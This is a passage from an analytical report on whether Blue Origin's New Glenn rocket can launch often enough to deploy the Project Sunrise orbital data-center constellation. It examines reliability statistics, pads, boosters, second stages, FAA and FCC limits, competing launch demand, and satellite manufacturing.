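Blue Origin has still rebuilt quickly. Some industry sources had expected repairs to take more than a year, but a launch on 22 January would come less than eight months after the explosion. It would also come 278 days after the previous flight, slightly less than the gap between the first and second flights.

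The January flight is due to carry a Blue Ring vehicle, so Blue Origin would be risking its own spacecraft instead of a customer's. The flight would test the second-stage repairs, the modified engine valves and the new pad procedure together. The planned orbit ranges from 400 to 45,000 km, so even a perfect flight would show little about carrying heavy batches of satellites to sun-synchronous orbit.

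### Plans and results

Around the time of New Glenn's first launch, Limp expected six to eight flights in 2025, but the rocket made two. For 2026 he wanted eight to twelve and said the company had "plenty of hardware" for them (Pashankar and Ludlow, 2026, *Blue Origin launches New Glenn, suffers issue deploying craft*). The next launch is now due in January 2027, so 2026 will almost certainly end with one flight, bringing the two-year total to three, compared with the 14 to 20 planned.

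The explosion explains only part of the shortfall. Limp gave the 2026 figure just before the April launch, when more than a quarter of the year had passed without a flight. If the fourth flight had gone ahead in early June and others had followed every month, New Glenn would have finished the year with eight launches, the bottom of the range. Monthly launches would have been a big change for a rocket whose shortest gap between flights was more than five months.

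New Glenn's second flight, in 2025, was about half a year late, although no explosion had delayed it. The first flight's payload had reached orbit, and the FAA had closed its investigation of the lost first stage in time for a launch in late spring.

New Glenn's missed early targets are a good reason to discount Blue Origin's forecasts, including any for Project Sunrise. Such misses are normal for a new rocket, though, and do not prove that New Glenn will always fly rarely.

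### How reliable is New Glenn?

New Glenn's three flights have shown that the design can reach orbit, land its first stage and fly that stage again, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it will succeed.

If every flight has the same chance of success, p, and no flight's result affects another's, the probability of exactly two successes in three flights is 3p²(1 − p).

| True success rate | Chance of two successes in three |
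|---:|---:|
| 50% | 38% |
| 67% | 44% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 14% |
| 98% | 6% |

A rocket with a 50% success rate is about as likely to produce New Glenn's record as one with an 80% success rate. Even a very reliable rocket would sometimes have the same record.

The 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of this uncertainty, runs **from 9% to 99%**. If the true success rate p were at the lower end, two or more successes in three flights would happen only 2.5% of the time (3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.094). If it were at the upper end, two or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time (1 − p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.992).

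A Bayesian estimate gives a somewhat narrower range because it adds a starting assumption about the rocket's success rate. If every rate from zero to 100% seemed equally likely before the first flight, the record implies a 60% chance of success on the next flight, with a 95% range of 19% to 93%. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since rockets worldwide succeeded on 97.6% of attempts in 2025, though most of those attempts used mature designs, which fail less often than new ones.

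The second stage of Japan's H3, for example, failed to ignite on the rocket's first flight in 2023. The rocket then had a run of successes before failing again in December 2025, when a shock as the nose cone separated damaged the satellite's mount. The satellite fell off, and the second stage reached orbit without it. Vulcan, another new rocket, had trouble with a solid-fuel booster in February 2026 and had not returned to flight by early August.

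These cases also show why a constant success rate is a crude assumption. Engineers fix the faults they find, so later flights should be safer than early ones, but other faults can remain. New Glenn had three mishaps in 16 months, each with a different cause: first-stage engines that did not restart, a frozen hydraulic line in the second stage, and a faulty oxygen valve.

The flight record excludes the May explosion because it did not happen during a launch attempt. Counting it as a failed attempt would make the record two successes in four, with a confidence interval of 7% to 93% for the success rate.

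Narrowing these ranges would take many more flights. If New Glenn's next 90 flights all succeeded, Blue Origin could say with 95% confidence that the rocket's success rate was above 95%, even counting the failure in April. At Project Sunrise's baseline rate of 82 launches a year, 90 flights would take about 13 months.

If New Glenn kept failing one time in three, deploying the constellation would take 1,720 launches instead of 1,147. Blue Origin would be unlikely to keep launching at that failure rate, so the more realistic danger is a rare accident that stops all launches for months.

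If one launch campaign in 100 ended in an explosion that closed the pad for eight months, Blue Origin would have to launch at a rate of about 180 a year whenever the pad was open to average 82 launches a year from a single pad. Explosions would be that frequent if each of the first stage's seven engines had a 1-in-700 chance of failing destructively in each campaign. A second pad would let Blue Origin keep flying during repairs, unless the fault also grounded the rocket.

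## Whether New Glenn could fly often enough

Pads are only one limit on New Glenn's launch rate. Each flight also needs a first stage and a place to land it, a new second stage, a building where technicians prepare the satellites, time on the launch range and permission from the FAA.

A rate of 100 launches a year is a useful test for New Glenn because it lies between the rates needed to deploy Project Sunrise and to maintain it. At 45 satellites per launch, deploying the constellation evenly over fourteen years would take 82 launches a year, and keeping it full would take 115 a year if the satellites lasted ten years.

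| | December 2026 | For 100 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| FAA limit at Cape Canaveral | 12 a year | 100 a year |
| Launch pads | one, under repair | two, at Falcon 9's average pace |
| First stages | one that has flown, two under construction | nine, if each flies every 30 days |
| Second stages | 11 in production, two at a test site | 100 new ones a year |
| Second-stage engines | output unclear | 200 a year for the 7x2, 400 for the 9x4 |
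| Landing ships | one | two or three |
| Payload preparation | building for 16 missions a year under construction | 100 missions a year |

### The license

Blue Origin may launch New Glenn up to 12 times a year from Launch Complex 36, according to the FAA's *Blue Origin New Glenn*. At 45 satellites per launch, it could deploy 540 a year and would need about 96 years to deploy all 51,600. At 33 per launch, the estimate for one-ton satellites going to 500 km, it would need about 130 years.

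At twelve launches a year, Blue Origin would miss even the FCC's longer timetable. After nine years it would have launched 4,860 satellites, 300 fewer than the 10% of the constellation due by then.

The limit of 12 launches a year predates New Glenn's first flight. In *Blue Origin working towards making the Cape its Orbital Launch Site*, Bergin and Munson (2017) described an environmental report based on up to that many launches. The limit probably reflects what Blue Origin once expected to need, so it isn't good evidence of how many launches the site could handle.

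GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026) reports that the FAA is reviewing a proposal to raise the limit to 50 launches a year. That many launches could carry 2,250 satellites a year, which would cut the deployment time to 23 years. Blue Origin could then meet the FCC's 50% milestone after twelve years, but would have deployed only 61% of the constellation after fourteen.

SpaceX's experience suggests that regulators will allow more launches once a company can fly them. The FAA's *SpaceX Falcon SLC-40 Environmental Assessment (EA)* covered an increase from 50 to 120 Falcon 9 launches a year at one Florida pad. The FAA published the draft in March 2025, and SpaceX received approval the same year, according to Spaceflight Now's *Department of the Air Force, FAA clear SpaceX to launch*. The FAA's *NEPA Documents* show an increase from 36 to 50 launches a year in California.

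Blue Origin would need at least two such increases to reach 100 launches a year from Florida. It will also need a new license. The FAA issued the current one in December 2024 for five years, according to West Hawaii Today's *FAA issues launch license for Blue Origin New Glenn rocket* (2024). That license will expire when Blue Origin hopes to be flying several times a week.

### Pads

One hundred launches a year means one every 3.7 days. New Glenn has never flown twice within five months, although a shortage of finished rockets probably limited it more than the pad did.

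SpaceX launched Falcon 9 165 times in 2025 from three pads, an average of 55 launches per pad, or one every 6.6 days. At that pace, two pads could handle 100 New Glenn launches a year, with room for 10 more. Maintaining Project Sunrise's 51,600 satellites, if each lasts five years, would take 229 launches a year carrying 45 satellites each, which would require five pads.

New Glenn may occupy its pad longer than Falcon 9 does, because Blue Origin's new crane procedure leaves more of the assembly to be done there. SpaceX attaches the satellites in a hangar, rolls the complete rocket out on its side and tips it upright. The advantage of the crane procedure is that Blue Origin can use the same method at two pads, Spaceflight Now reported in June.

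### First stages

The number of boosters a launch rate requires depends on how soon each one can fly again:

boosters = launches per year × days between flights / 365

Blue Origin has reflown only one booster, 157 days after its previous launch. At that pace, 100 launches a year would take about 43 boosters. If each booster flew every 30 days, eight or nine would be enough. SpaceX reflew one Falcon 9 booster after nine days in 2025. At that pace three would be enough, though no company could count on matching its fastest turnaround every time.

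Blue Origin has made a respectable start on booster reuse, given that SpaceX's first reused booster went nearly a year between flights. But Blue Origin's reflight used replacement engines, so the company hasn't yet shown how quickly it can inspect and reuse a complete booster. It plans to add refurbishment capacity near the pad "to support a higher launch cadence", a spokesperson said in Trade and Industry Development's *Blue Origin to Construct Rocket Refurbishment Facility Near New Glenn Launch Pad*.

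Boosters also wear out. Blue Origin designed New Glenn's for at least 25 flights, so 100 launches a year would use up four. Crashes would add to that. If a booster lands successfully with probability p and retires after 25 flights, it makes on average

(1 − p²⁵) / (1 − p) flights

If 95% of landings succeed, a booster would average about 14 flights, and Blue Origin would have to build seven boosters a year. At the success rate so far, two in three, a booster would average only three flights, and the company would have to build 33 a year.

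Building seven boosters a year would take 49 BE-4 engines, if the engines last as long as the rest of the stage. If Blue Origin had to replace all seven engines on a booster after every flight, it would need about 700 a year. New Glenn also doesn't get every BE-4 that Blue Origin builds, because United Launch Alliance uses two on each Vulcan and discards them after one flight. It is unclear how many BE-4s Blue Origin builds a year.

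### A new second stage for every flight

One hundred launches need 100 new second stages, however quickly the boosters come back.

On 4 December, Blue Origin reported that a second stage had passed its acceptance test at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. Another was waiting there and 11 were in production, according to GeekRadar. The number in production doesn't reveal the production rate, because that also depends on how long each stage takes to build:

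stages per year = stages in production / years to build one

If a stage takes six months to build, Blue Origin can produce 22 a year with 11 in production at a time. To produce 100 a year with 11 in production, it would have to build each in 40 days. If a stage takes a year to build, it would need 100 in production at once.

Testing at Stennis should help a little, because a stage that has already fired its engines there needs less time on the launch pad.

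The Next Web's *Blue Origin commits another $600m to its Florida campus* also argues that the second stage is the main constraint. It cites April's failed flight and Dave Limp's remark that a new upper-stage factory will let the company deliver more mass and volume to orbit. The remark is weak evidence, since Limp was talking about payload size. A stronger reason to agree is that every launch needs a newly built second stage.

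SpaceX has largely solved the same problem with Falcon 9. *SpaceX is superb at reusing boosters, but how about building upper stages?* describes a launch every 2.7 days, each with a newly built upper stage. Falcon 9's upper stage is 3.7 meters wide and has one engine. New Glenn's is seven meters wide and has two engines, and the 9x4 version will have four. These engines burn liquid hydrogen, which is harder to store and handle than Falcon 9's kerosene.

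With one-ton satellites and the advertised payloads, deploying the constellation on the larger 9x4 rocket would take 738 launches instead of 1,147. But it would use up 2,952 second-stage engines instead of 2,294, about 29% more.

Stoke Space, a startup developing a fully reusable rocket, says no company has launched more than 20 times a year without reusing at least part of its rockets. Stoke has a commercial interest in this claim, but the history of private launch companies supports it. The Soviet Union's state program launched far more, flying 47 expendable Soyuz-U rockets in 1979. Building 100 second stages a year is a large industrial job, but SpaceX already builds more than that.

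### Ships, buildings and the range

New Glenn's boosters land on a single ship, the *Jacklyn*. If it took a week to sail out, catch a booster, bring it back and unload it, one ship could support 52 launches a year, and 100 launches would need two ships. If bad weather and maintenance stretched the average to ten days, 100 launches would need three. Under its new contract with Amazon, Blue Origin is to add transport and landing vessels, though neither company has said how many. Boosters could also land ashore, but the propellant needed to fly back would reduce the payload.

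Satellites also need a place to be prepared for launch. Blue Origin has started constructing a facility that can handle up to 16 missions a year, with four large bays for preparing payloads and two for sealing them inside the nose cone, according to WFTV's *Blue Origin breaks ground on new payload processing facility at Cape Canaveral* (2026). New Glenn won't get all 16, because Blue Origin is building the facility with the US government and will share it with other rockets that carry national security missions. Batches of identical satellites are simpler to prepare than one-off spacecraft, and Project Sunrise would need a building for that work similar to the one Amazon has in Florida.

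The launch range could be harder to expand, because Blue Origin doesn't control it. The US Space Force runs the Eastern Range, the area of Florida coast and Atlantic Ocean where it tracks rockets and keeps people out of their way. SpaceX's limit of 120 Falcon 9 launches a year covers only one pad. NASASpaceflight's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026) lists up to 44 Starship launches a year at a second site and up to 76 at a third. If SpaceX used all of these, it would launch 240 times a year. Another 100 New Glenn launches would bring the total to 340, almost one a day, without counting any other company.

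SpaceX may never use its full allowance, especially if Starship takes over work from Falcon 9. But each launch of a large methane-fueled rocket requires a much larger no-fly zone, because regulators for now treat liquid oxygen and methane as equal in explosive power to TNT, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. Starship and New Glenn's first stage both burn these propellants. In the worst case in two federal reports, Starship launches in Florida would delay nearly 12,000 airline flights a year.

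In 2024, Blue Origin suggested that the FAA limit how often SpaceX could launch Starship from Florida. Other companies could now make the same argument about New Glenn.

### What Blue Origin plans to build

Blue Origin said in October that it wants to fly several times a week by the end of the decade. "Launching at a high cadence requires a connected system," the company wrote, meaning factories, payload buildings, pads and booster refurbishment. Slashdot's *Blue Origin Announces $330M Upgrades to Rocket Facilities* (2026) quotes CNBC's report that the company will add two launch and landing pads in Florida.

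If "several" means two a week, the goal is 104 launches a year. Suppose New Glenn maintained that rate from the start of 2030 and carried only Project Sunrise satellites, 45 at a time. It would have launched 51,480 satellites, almost the full constellation, by the start of 2041, when the fourteen-year timetable would end for a license granted in January 2027. At 33 per launch, it would have launched 37,752, or 73%. Blue Origin's goal would therefore be roughly enough at 45 satellites per launch, but it would leave no room for a late start, other customers or replacing worn-out satellites.

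One of the new pads, LC-36B, will serve the 9x4, and the 7x2 will keep the pad now under repair, according to Blue Origin's *Returning Launch Complex 36 to Two Pads*. If each version can use only its own pad, an explosion at either would ground that version until repairs were finished, though the company presents the return to two pads partly as a way to make its operations more resilient. Crews have also started constructing a building for assembling the 9x4 and preparing boosters to fly again.

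The 9x4 would reduce the number of launches, but it has not flown yet and needs its own boosters. If 100 launches a year were split evenly between the two versions and each booster flew once every 30 days, Blue Origin would need ten boosters, compared with nine if it used only one version. The Aerospace Corporation (2026), a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, warns that very large rockets can reach a point of diminishing returns, where extra capacity requires too much money, time or complexity. Project Sunrise has so many satellites to launch that its rockets are unlikely to fly half-empty, which is the usual problem with big rockets.

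In November, Blue Origin also announced an optional third stage for New Glenn, meant for distant orbits, and Northstar, a booster engine with 715,000 pounds of thrust. A lighter, more powerful engine could raise the payload, but Blue Origin would have to learn to build it in quantity while trying to increase production of its other hardware.

A pad in California would suit Project Sunrise's near-polar orbits best. *New Glenn*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists Space Launch Complex 9 at Vandenberg as a future site, but Blue Origin has not developed it yet. SpaceX has flown some polar missions from Florida since 2020, so the Florida pads can partly substitute for a California pad.

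California also has drawbacks. New Glenn's stages are too wide for ordinary roads, so Blue Origin would probably have to send them from its Florida factory by sea. Boosters could stay in California between flights, but every launch would need a new second stage from Florida. A rate of 82 launches a year would exceed the 50 that the FAA documents allowed Falcon 9 at its Vandenberg pad.

The October upgrades reportedly cost $330 million. That is apparently separate from an earlier manufacturing expansion, which Space Florida's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces $600M Blue Origin Manufacturing Expansion, 500 High-Wage Jobs* put at $600 million. The $600 million is going into the factory that would build more second stages, where spending will probably increase the launch rate most.

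On 7 December 2026 Blue Origin announced that it had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation above $140 billion. The round was the company's first outside funding, according to The News International's *Nvidia and OpenAI join Blue Origin’s $10 billion raise* (2026). Bezos and the investment firm Coatue led it, and Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI took part. Blue Origin says the money will pay for more frequent New Glenn launches and support TeraWave and Project Sunrise, but has not said how much each will get.

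Ten billion dollars would easily cover the announced construction but not the launches. The encyclopedia entry gives the cost of a New Glenn launch as $68 million to $110 million. At those prices, $10 billion would buy 91 to 147 launches, and the 1,147 needed to fill the constellation once would cost $78 billion to $126 billion. Frequent reuse should lower the cost, and Blue Origin pays less than its customers do. Still, Project Sunrise would need much more than $10 billion or a large income from its first satellites.

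### How Falcon 9 did it

Falcon 9 is the only rocket that has flown more than 100 times in a year. The table gives its orbital launches, excluding Falcon Heavy, through 2025, the last full year. Falcon 9 had flown three times by May 2012 and New Glenn had flown three times by April 2026, so the third column adds 14 to each year. The last column shows how many Project Sunrise satellites New Glenn would have launched from 2027 onward if it matched Falcon 9's launches on this schedule and carried 45 satellites on every flight.

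| Falcon 9 year | Launches | Same point for New Glenn | Satellites launched by year's end |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2010 | 2 | 2024 | – |
| 2011 | 0 | 2025 | – |
| 2012 | 2 | 2026 | – |
| 2013 | 3 | 2027 | 135 |
| 2014 | 6 | 2028 | 405 |
| 2015 | 7 | 2029 | 720 |
| 2016 | 8 | 2030 | 1,080 |
| 2017 | 18 | 2031 | 1,890 |
| 2018 | 20 | 2032 | 2,790 |
| 2019 | 11 | 2033 | 3,285 |
| 2020 | 25 | 2034 | 4,410 |
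| 2021 | 31 | 2035 | 5,805 |
| 2022 | 60 | 2036 | 8,505 |
| 2023 | 91 | 2037 | 12,600 |
| 2024 | 132 | 2038 | 18,540 |
| 2025 | 165 | 2039 | 25,965 |

SpaceX took eleven years to go from three launches a year to more than 100. If Blue Origin followed the same path and received a license in January 2027, it would barely meet the 10% milestone at the start of 2036 and would reach the 50% milestone nearly a year late. Even if it flew 165 times in 2040, it would have launched about 33,400 satellites by the start of 2041, roughly two-thirds of the total.

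Blue Origin's own goal of going from one launch in 2026 to 104 in 2030 is far steeper, requiring the launch rate to more than triple every year for four years. Falcon 9's launch rate grew by about 76% a year in its best three-year run, from 11 launches in 2019 to 60 in 2022, and 2019 was an unusually slow year. From 2021 to 2024, as Falcon 9 passed 100 launches a year, its rate grew by about 62% a year.

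There are good reasons to expect New Glenn's launch rate to rise faster than Falcon 9's did. SpaceX first landed a booster on Falcon 9's 20th flight and first reflew one on its 32nd, while Blue Origin had done both by New Glenn's third. Blue Origin also starts with more money than SpaceX did, and SpaceX has already shown that frequent reuse works. In Summit's *Running the Algorithm*, SpaceX's head of launch, Kiko Dontchev, says the company put most of its innovation into reuse.

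Falcon 9 also spent years with too little to launch. Its launch rate dropped in 2019, then rose sharply as SpaceX began launching its own Starlink satellites in large batches. New Glenn could skip that slow period if Project Sunrise or TeraWave has satellites ready early. At its advertised payload, the New Glenn 7x2 would also carry more than twice as much per flight as a Falcon 9 whose booster lands.

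Other differences suggest that New Glenn's launch rate would rise more slowly than Falcon 9's did. SpaceX settled on a nearly final version of Falcon 9 in 2018, before its launch rate grew fastest, while Blue Origin plans to introduce a larger rocket and a new engine during its own period of fastest growth. SpaceX could also keep flying from other pads after an accident at one of them. Florida's launch range was less busy when SpaceX was expanding, whereas New Glenn would be adding flights to a range already crowded with SpaceX launches.

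In a middle scenario, New Glenn launches six times in 2027 and its launch rate then grows 62% a year, as Falcon 9's did from 2021 to 2024. That gives about 25 launches in 2030 and 108 in 2033. If the rate stayed at 108 a year, Blue Origin could launch about 46,000 satellites by the start of 2041, at 45 satellites per flight. If the rate rose to 165 in 2034 and stayed there, the company could finish launching all 51,600 during 2039. At 33 satellites per flight, even the higher launch rate would leave it about 4,500 short at the start of 2041.

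## Who else needs New Glenn's launches

The launch estimates so far assumed that New Glenn would carry only Project Sunrise satellites. But Amazon alone has booked 144 launches on the rocket, which has flown three times, and Blue Origin's own TeraWave network could need a similar number. Deploying Project Sunrise at an even pace over fourteen years would take 82 launches a year. If the other work took 35 more, New Glenn would have to fly 117 times a year.

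### The launches already promised

| Customer | New Glenn launches | Status | Dates |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Amazon Leo, first generation | 24 | on contract | no flights yet; full constellation due by July 2029 |
| Amazon Leo, second generation and phone service | 120 | on contract | from 2029 |
| Google, Project Suncatcher | 1 | on contract | 2029 |
| AST SpaceMobile | not published | on contract | one flight, in April 2026 |
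| NASA, crewed Moon landings | several per landing | contract for the lander | from the late 2020s |
| NASA, VIPER Moon rover | 1 | option | late 2027 |
| US Space Force | 7 | expected, if it certifies the rocket | after certification |

Amazon (2026) says the 120 launches it added on 3 December will carry more than 5,000 satellites, with 50 flights on the 7x2 and 70 on the larger 9x4. That averages about 42 satellites per launch, even though most flights use the larger rocket and Amazon's orbits are easier to reach than Project Sunrise's. The same flights could carry about 7,300 of Amazon's first-generation satellites, so the new ones must be roughly one and a half times as heavy or bulky. Blue Origin would also fit fewer data-center satellites on each launch if they grew.

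In 2022 Amazon booked 12 New Glenn launches with options for 15 more, a total of 27, but it now lists 24. Behind the Black's *Amazon buys ten more launches from SpaceX* infers that Amazon dropped three because it was unhappy with Blue Origin's pace. A signed order can therefore shrink if New Glenn keeps flying rarely, which would free capacity but also cost Blue Origin money.

The government work is less certain. In April 2025, the Space Force said it expected to give Blue Origin seven national security missions, provided New Glenn earned certification. According to SatNews, the rocket had made two of the four required flights by March 2026. Its next flight failed to deliver its satellite.

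Blue Origin's 2023 NASA contract for a crewed Moon lander covers only a few landings, but it could require more launches than that because the company plans to refuel the lander in space. The first of its smaller cargo landers, Blue Moon Mark 1, also needs a New Glenn launch. NASA said in September 2025 that it would review that flight before deciding whether to send its VIPER rover on a second Mark 1.

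Google's single launch is planned for 2029 (SatNews, *Google Selects Blue Origin’s New Glenn Rocket for 2029 AI Satellite Launch*, 2026). AST SpaceMobile may need New Glenn less in the long run, since it has unveiled its own rocket, Blacklift. But in September NASA chose Blue Origin to build a communications network at Mars, under a contract worth up to $700 million (Jewett, *Blue Origin Wins Award for NASA’s Mars Telecommunications Network*, 2026). New Glenn is the obvious rocket to launch that network.

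### TeraWave

Blue Origin has to launch at least part of TeraWave before Project Sunrise can send much data to the ground. Blue Origin says TeraWave's 5,280 low-orbit satellites would give each customer up to 144 gigabits per second, and its 128 medium-orbit satellites would have laser links of up to 6 terabits per second. The low-orbit satellites would fly at about 520 to 540 km and the medium-orbit ones at roughly 8,000 to 24,200 km, according to Particle.news' *Blue Origin Unveils TeraWave, a 5,408-Satellite Enterprise Network Targeting 6 Tbps Links*.

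Blue Origin has not published the mass of the Project Sunrise satellites or how many launches they will need. Amazon Leo offers a rough guide, because it is also a broadband network in low orbit. New Glenn's 7x2 version was due to carry 48 Leo satellites on its fourth flight, and Amazon says the 9x4 version could carry more than 70.

| TeraWave satellites in low orbit | Launches on the 7x2 | Launches on the 9x4 |
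|---|---:|---:|
| As heavy as Amazon's first generation | 110 | 76 |
| Twice as heavy | 220 | 151 |

The medium-orbit satellites would add perhaps 10 to 22 launches. New Glenn can carry 13.6 tons to geostationary transfer orbit, enough for 13 one-ton satellites or six two-ton ones per flight. The satellites could then use electric thrusters to reach their final orbit. With these launches included, all of TeraWave would take 86 to 242 launches, or about 120 if its satellites resemble Amazon's and fly on the 7x2.

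Project Sunrise would not have to wait for all of TeraWave's satellites. Amazon was preparing to begin service in December with about 13% of its first constellation in orbit. The same share of TeraWave's low-orbit satellites would be about 690, or 15 launches of the 7x2. TeraWave might need a larger share because Amazon's satellites orbit somewhat higher and each covers more ground.

SatNews reported in March that the first TeraWave satellites, due in the last quarter of 2027, would launch on the 9x4, which has not flown yet. Blue Origin could switch them to the 7x2 if the larger rocket is late, but Amazon will want 7x2 launches too.

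### What would be left for Project Sunrise

Amazon has not said how quickly it wants its 120 launches, and the pace matters a great deal. The next table uses three assumptions about how many New Glenn flights other work would take each year in the early and middle 2030s:

- **Light demand, 20 a year:** Amazon spreads its launches over twelve years, TeraWave takes 86 over the same period, and everyone else needs three a year.
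- **Medium demand, 35 a year:** Amazon's launches and 120 for TeraWave each take eight years, and everyone else needs five a year.
- **Heavy demand, 60 a year:** Amazon finishes in six years, TeraWave needs 242 launches in eight, and everyone else needs ten a year.

| Launches left for Project Sunrise each year | New Glenn flies 25 times | 50 times | 100 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light demand | 5 | 30 | 80 |
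| Medium demand | 0 | 15 | 65 |
| Heavy demand | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Even if New Glenn flew 100 times a year, its other missions would leave fewer than the 82 annual launches that Project Sunrise needs. With medium demand, those missions would use 35 launches a year and leave 65 for Project Sunrise. At 45 satellites per launch, deploying all 51,600 would then take about 18 years. If New Glenn flew 50 times a year, only 15 launches would be left, and deployment would take 76 years.

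Little capacity is likely to be free before 2030. In the middle scenario described earlier, New Glenn would make about 25 flights from the start of 2027 to the end of July 2029. Amazon's first 24 launches would use almost all of those, leaving almost none for TeraWave. Amazon could finish its first constellation on other rockets, though it has recently had problems with those.

Both networks would still need launches once they were complete, because their satellites wear out too. If the satellites last seven years, maintaining 7,000 Amazon satellites and TeraWave's low-orbit fleet would take about 40 New Glenn launches a year. Amazon will probably launch some of its satellites with other companies.

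In the middle scenario, New Glenn levels off at 108 launches a year in 2033. If other missions use 35 launches a year from 2030 on, Blue Origin could launch about 21,000 Project Sunrise satellites by the start of 2039 and 27,700 by the start of 2041. If its license is granted in January 2027, the company would easily meet the FCC's 10% milestone but fall nearly 5,000 satellites short of the 50% milestone.

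### How the same orders could help

Blue Origin would need customers to help pay for a rocket line that can support 100 launches a year, unless Bezos and his investors covered the full cost. The new Amazon contract could be worth more than $10 billion, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026). At $10 billion, the contract would bring in about $83 million per launch. It would also equal more than twelve times Blue Origin's total 2025 revenue, which Nexithon Technologies' *Blue Origin's $10B Bet* (2026) puts at about $800 million.

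Besides extra ships, the contract covers a new pad at Cape Canaveral for the 9x4 and more New Glenn production, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon Buys 120 Blue Origin Rocket Launches*. Amazon's 70 launches on the 9x4 would use that pad only lightly. Over eight years, they average about nine a year, far below Falcon 9's 55 per pad. The rest of the pad's time could go to TeraWave and Project Sunrise.

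But Amazon calls the infrastructure "dedicated", and the companies have not published the terms. Amazon may have first claim on the pad, or Blue Origin may be free to use it whenever Amazon has nothing ready to fly.

The order will help less with second-stage production, since 120 launches over eight years require only 15 new second stages a year. A production line for that many is much smaller than Project Sunrise needs, though workers would get faster at building the stages and Blue Origin could copy the line.

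The orders look like an obstacle to Project Sunrise until about 2030 and a help after that. Blue Origin has no finished data-center satellite to launch in the next two or three years, so giving those flights to Amazon barely delays the project. The main conflict is between Amazon and TeraWave, which need the same few rockets at the same time. Blue Origin can postpone its own satellites without breaking a contract, so it is more likely to delay TeraWave than Amazon, and delaying TeraWave would also delay Project Sunrise.

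### Whether other rockets could help

Amazon has spread its launches among four companies, but Blue Origin would find little spare capacity outside SpaceX. Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026) describes the global industry as "struggling with rocket supply".

United Launch Alliance lost a rocket carrying 40 Amazon Leo satellites in November, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin*. In Europe, Arianespace ordered ten more Ariane 64 rockets in September and assigned six of them to Amazon, according to SatNews' *Arianespace Secures Contract for 10 Ariane 64 Launch Vehicles* (2026). An Ariane was due to carry 36 Leo satellites, with a combined weight of about 20 tons, in June. At that load, the ten new rockets could lift roughly 200 tons in total to Amazon's orbits, while Project Sunrise's 51,600 satellites would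 weigh 51,600 tons at one ton each. US export controls effectively rule out Chinese rockets.

SpaceX sells launches to its rivals. Amazon bought three Falcon 9 flights and then ten more, although Leo competes directly with Starlink. But Falcon 9 is too small to replace New Glenn for Project Sunrise. It lifts about 17 tons to low orbit when its booster lands. If its capacity to a sun-synchronous orbit is also a quarter lower, it could carry about 13 one-ton satellites per launch. Deploying the whole constellation would then take nearly 4,000 launches, or every Falcon 9 flight for 24 years at the 2025 rate.

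Falcon 9's price would also weaken Blue Origin's case for computing in orbit. At roughly $70 million per launch, Falcon 9 would cost about $5.4 million per ton. New Glenn would cost $2.1 million to $3.3 million per ton, based on its reported price of $68 million to $110 million and an estimated capacity of 33 tons to 500 km.

Starship is the only rocket that could make a large difference. If it delivers 100 tons to low orbit and 75 to a sun-synchronous one, about 50 launches a year would carry all the one-ton satellites Project Sunrise needs at an even pace. SatNews reported that SpaceX has asked the FAA to allow up to 456 Starship launches a year at its Texas site, about nine times that many. But SpaceX may launch less often than it requested, and it has to launch 100,000 of its own Starmind satellites by November 2035 to meet its first large milestone, so it would have to choose between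 those and a competitor's data centers.

By early December, Blue Origin had not announced any plan to buy launches from another company for Project Sunrise or TeraWave. SatNews describes the company's strategy as reducing dependence on outside suppliers. Buying a few launches would still make sense for TeraWave. If New Glenn were grounded again in 2028, Blue Origin could buy 29 Falcon 9 flights to launch the 690 satellites that might be enough to start service. This assumes that TeraWave satellites are the size of Amazon's Leo satellites, which have flown 24 to a Falcon 9.

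### Building the satellites

Amazon has built more satellites than it has been able to launch. It had built 1,000 by October, according to Jewett's *Amazon Hits 1,000 Sat Milestone; Blue Origin Bolsters Sat Manufacturing* (2026), and had just over 400 in orbit by early December. Blue Origin could instead have too few satellites to fill its launches, because it has never mass-produced one.

In October, Blue Origin announced Constellation Park, a satellite factory in Hutto, Texas. The company will spend $554.8 million on it and create more than 2,000 jobs, according to Waco Tribune-Herald's *Governor Abbott announces Blue Origin expansion in Hutto* (2026). TMTPost's *蓝色起源将在得州建设130万平方英尺制造园区*, a Chinese news brief, reports that the company expects to add those jobs over ten years. The brief lists solar arrays, electronics, TeraWave and a ground network called Quartz among the products, but not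 Project Sunrise. Blue Origin has not said how many satellites the factory will make each year.

To launch Project Sunrise evenly over fourteen years, Blue Origin would need about ten finished satellites a day, or 1,000 every 14 weeks. Amazon reached its first 1,000 satellites about a year and a half after it began launching them. If Project Sunrise's satellites lasted only five years, Blue Origin would need 28 a day to keep the constellation full.

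Project Sunrise's satellites would also be harder to build than broadband satellites. If each is as large as SpaceX's Starmind design, building ten a day would take about two square kilometers of solar panels a year, plus enough processors to draw some 360 megawatts. TeraWave would need the same factory first. Even at a modest pace of five years for TeraWave's low-orbit fleet, the factory would have to build about three more satellites a day.

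## What happens when a constellation misses its deadline

In the middle scenario, with other customers' launches included, Blue Origin would have about 21,000 Project Sunrise satellites in orbit at the start of 2039, short of the 25,800 due by then. The FCC would let the company keep operating the 21,000 and replace them as they wore out, but would cancel its authority for the other 30,600.

### Caps and bonds

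Under both Part 25 and Part 100, a company has 15 days after each deadline to show that it complied or admit that it did not. If it missed the deadline, the penalty applies automatically.

The Part 25 penalties appear in the eCFR's *Applications and Licenses*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A company with no working satellite after six years loses the whole license. If it has some in orbit but fewer than half, the FCC caps the constellation at that number. Either way, the company forfeits its surety bond to the US Treasury. The bond has to be at least

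A = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D/2,192

where D is the number of days since the FCC granted the license, up to a maximum of 2,192, or six years. By the six-year deadline the bond has grown to $5 million, less than a tenth of the reported price of one New Glenn launch. For a company planning tens of thousands of satellites, the cap is the penalty that matters. A company that meets the six-year deadline no longer needs the bond, so missing the nine-year one costs it only the satellites it has not launched.

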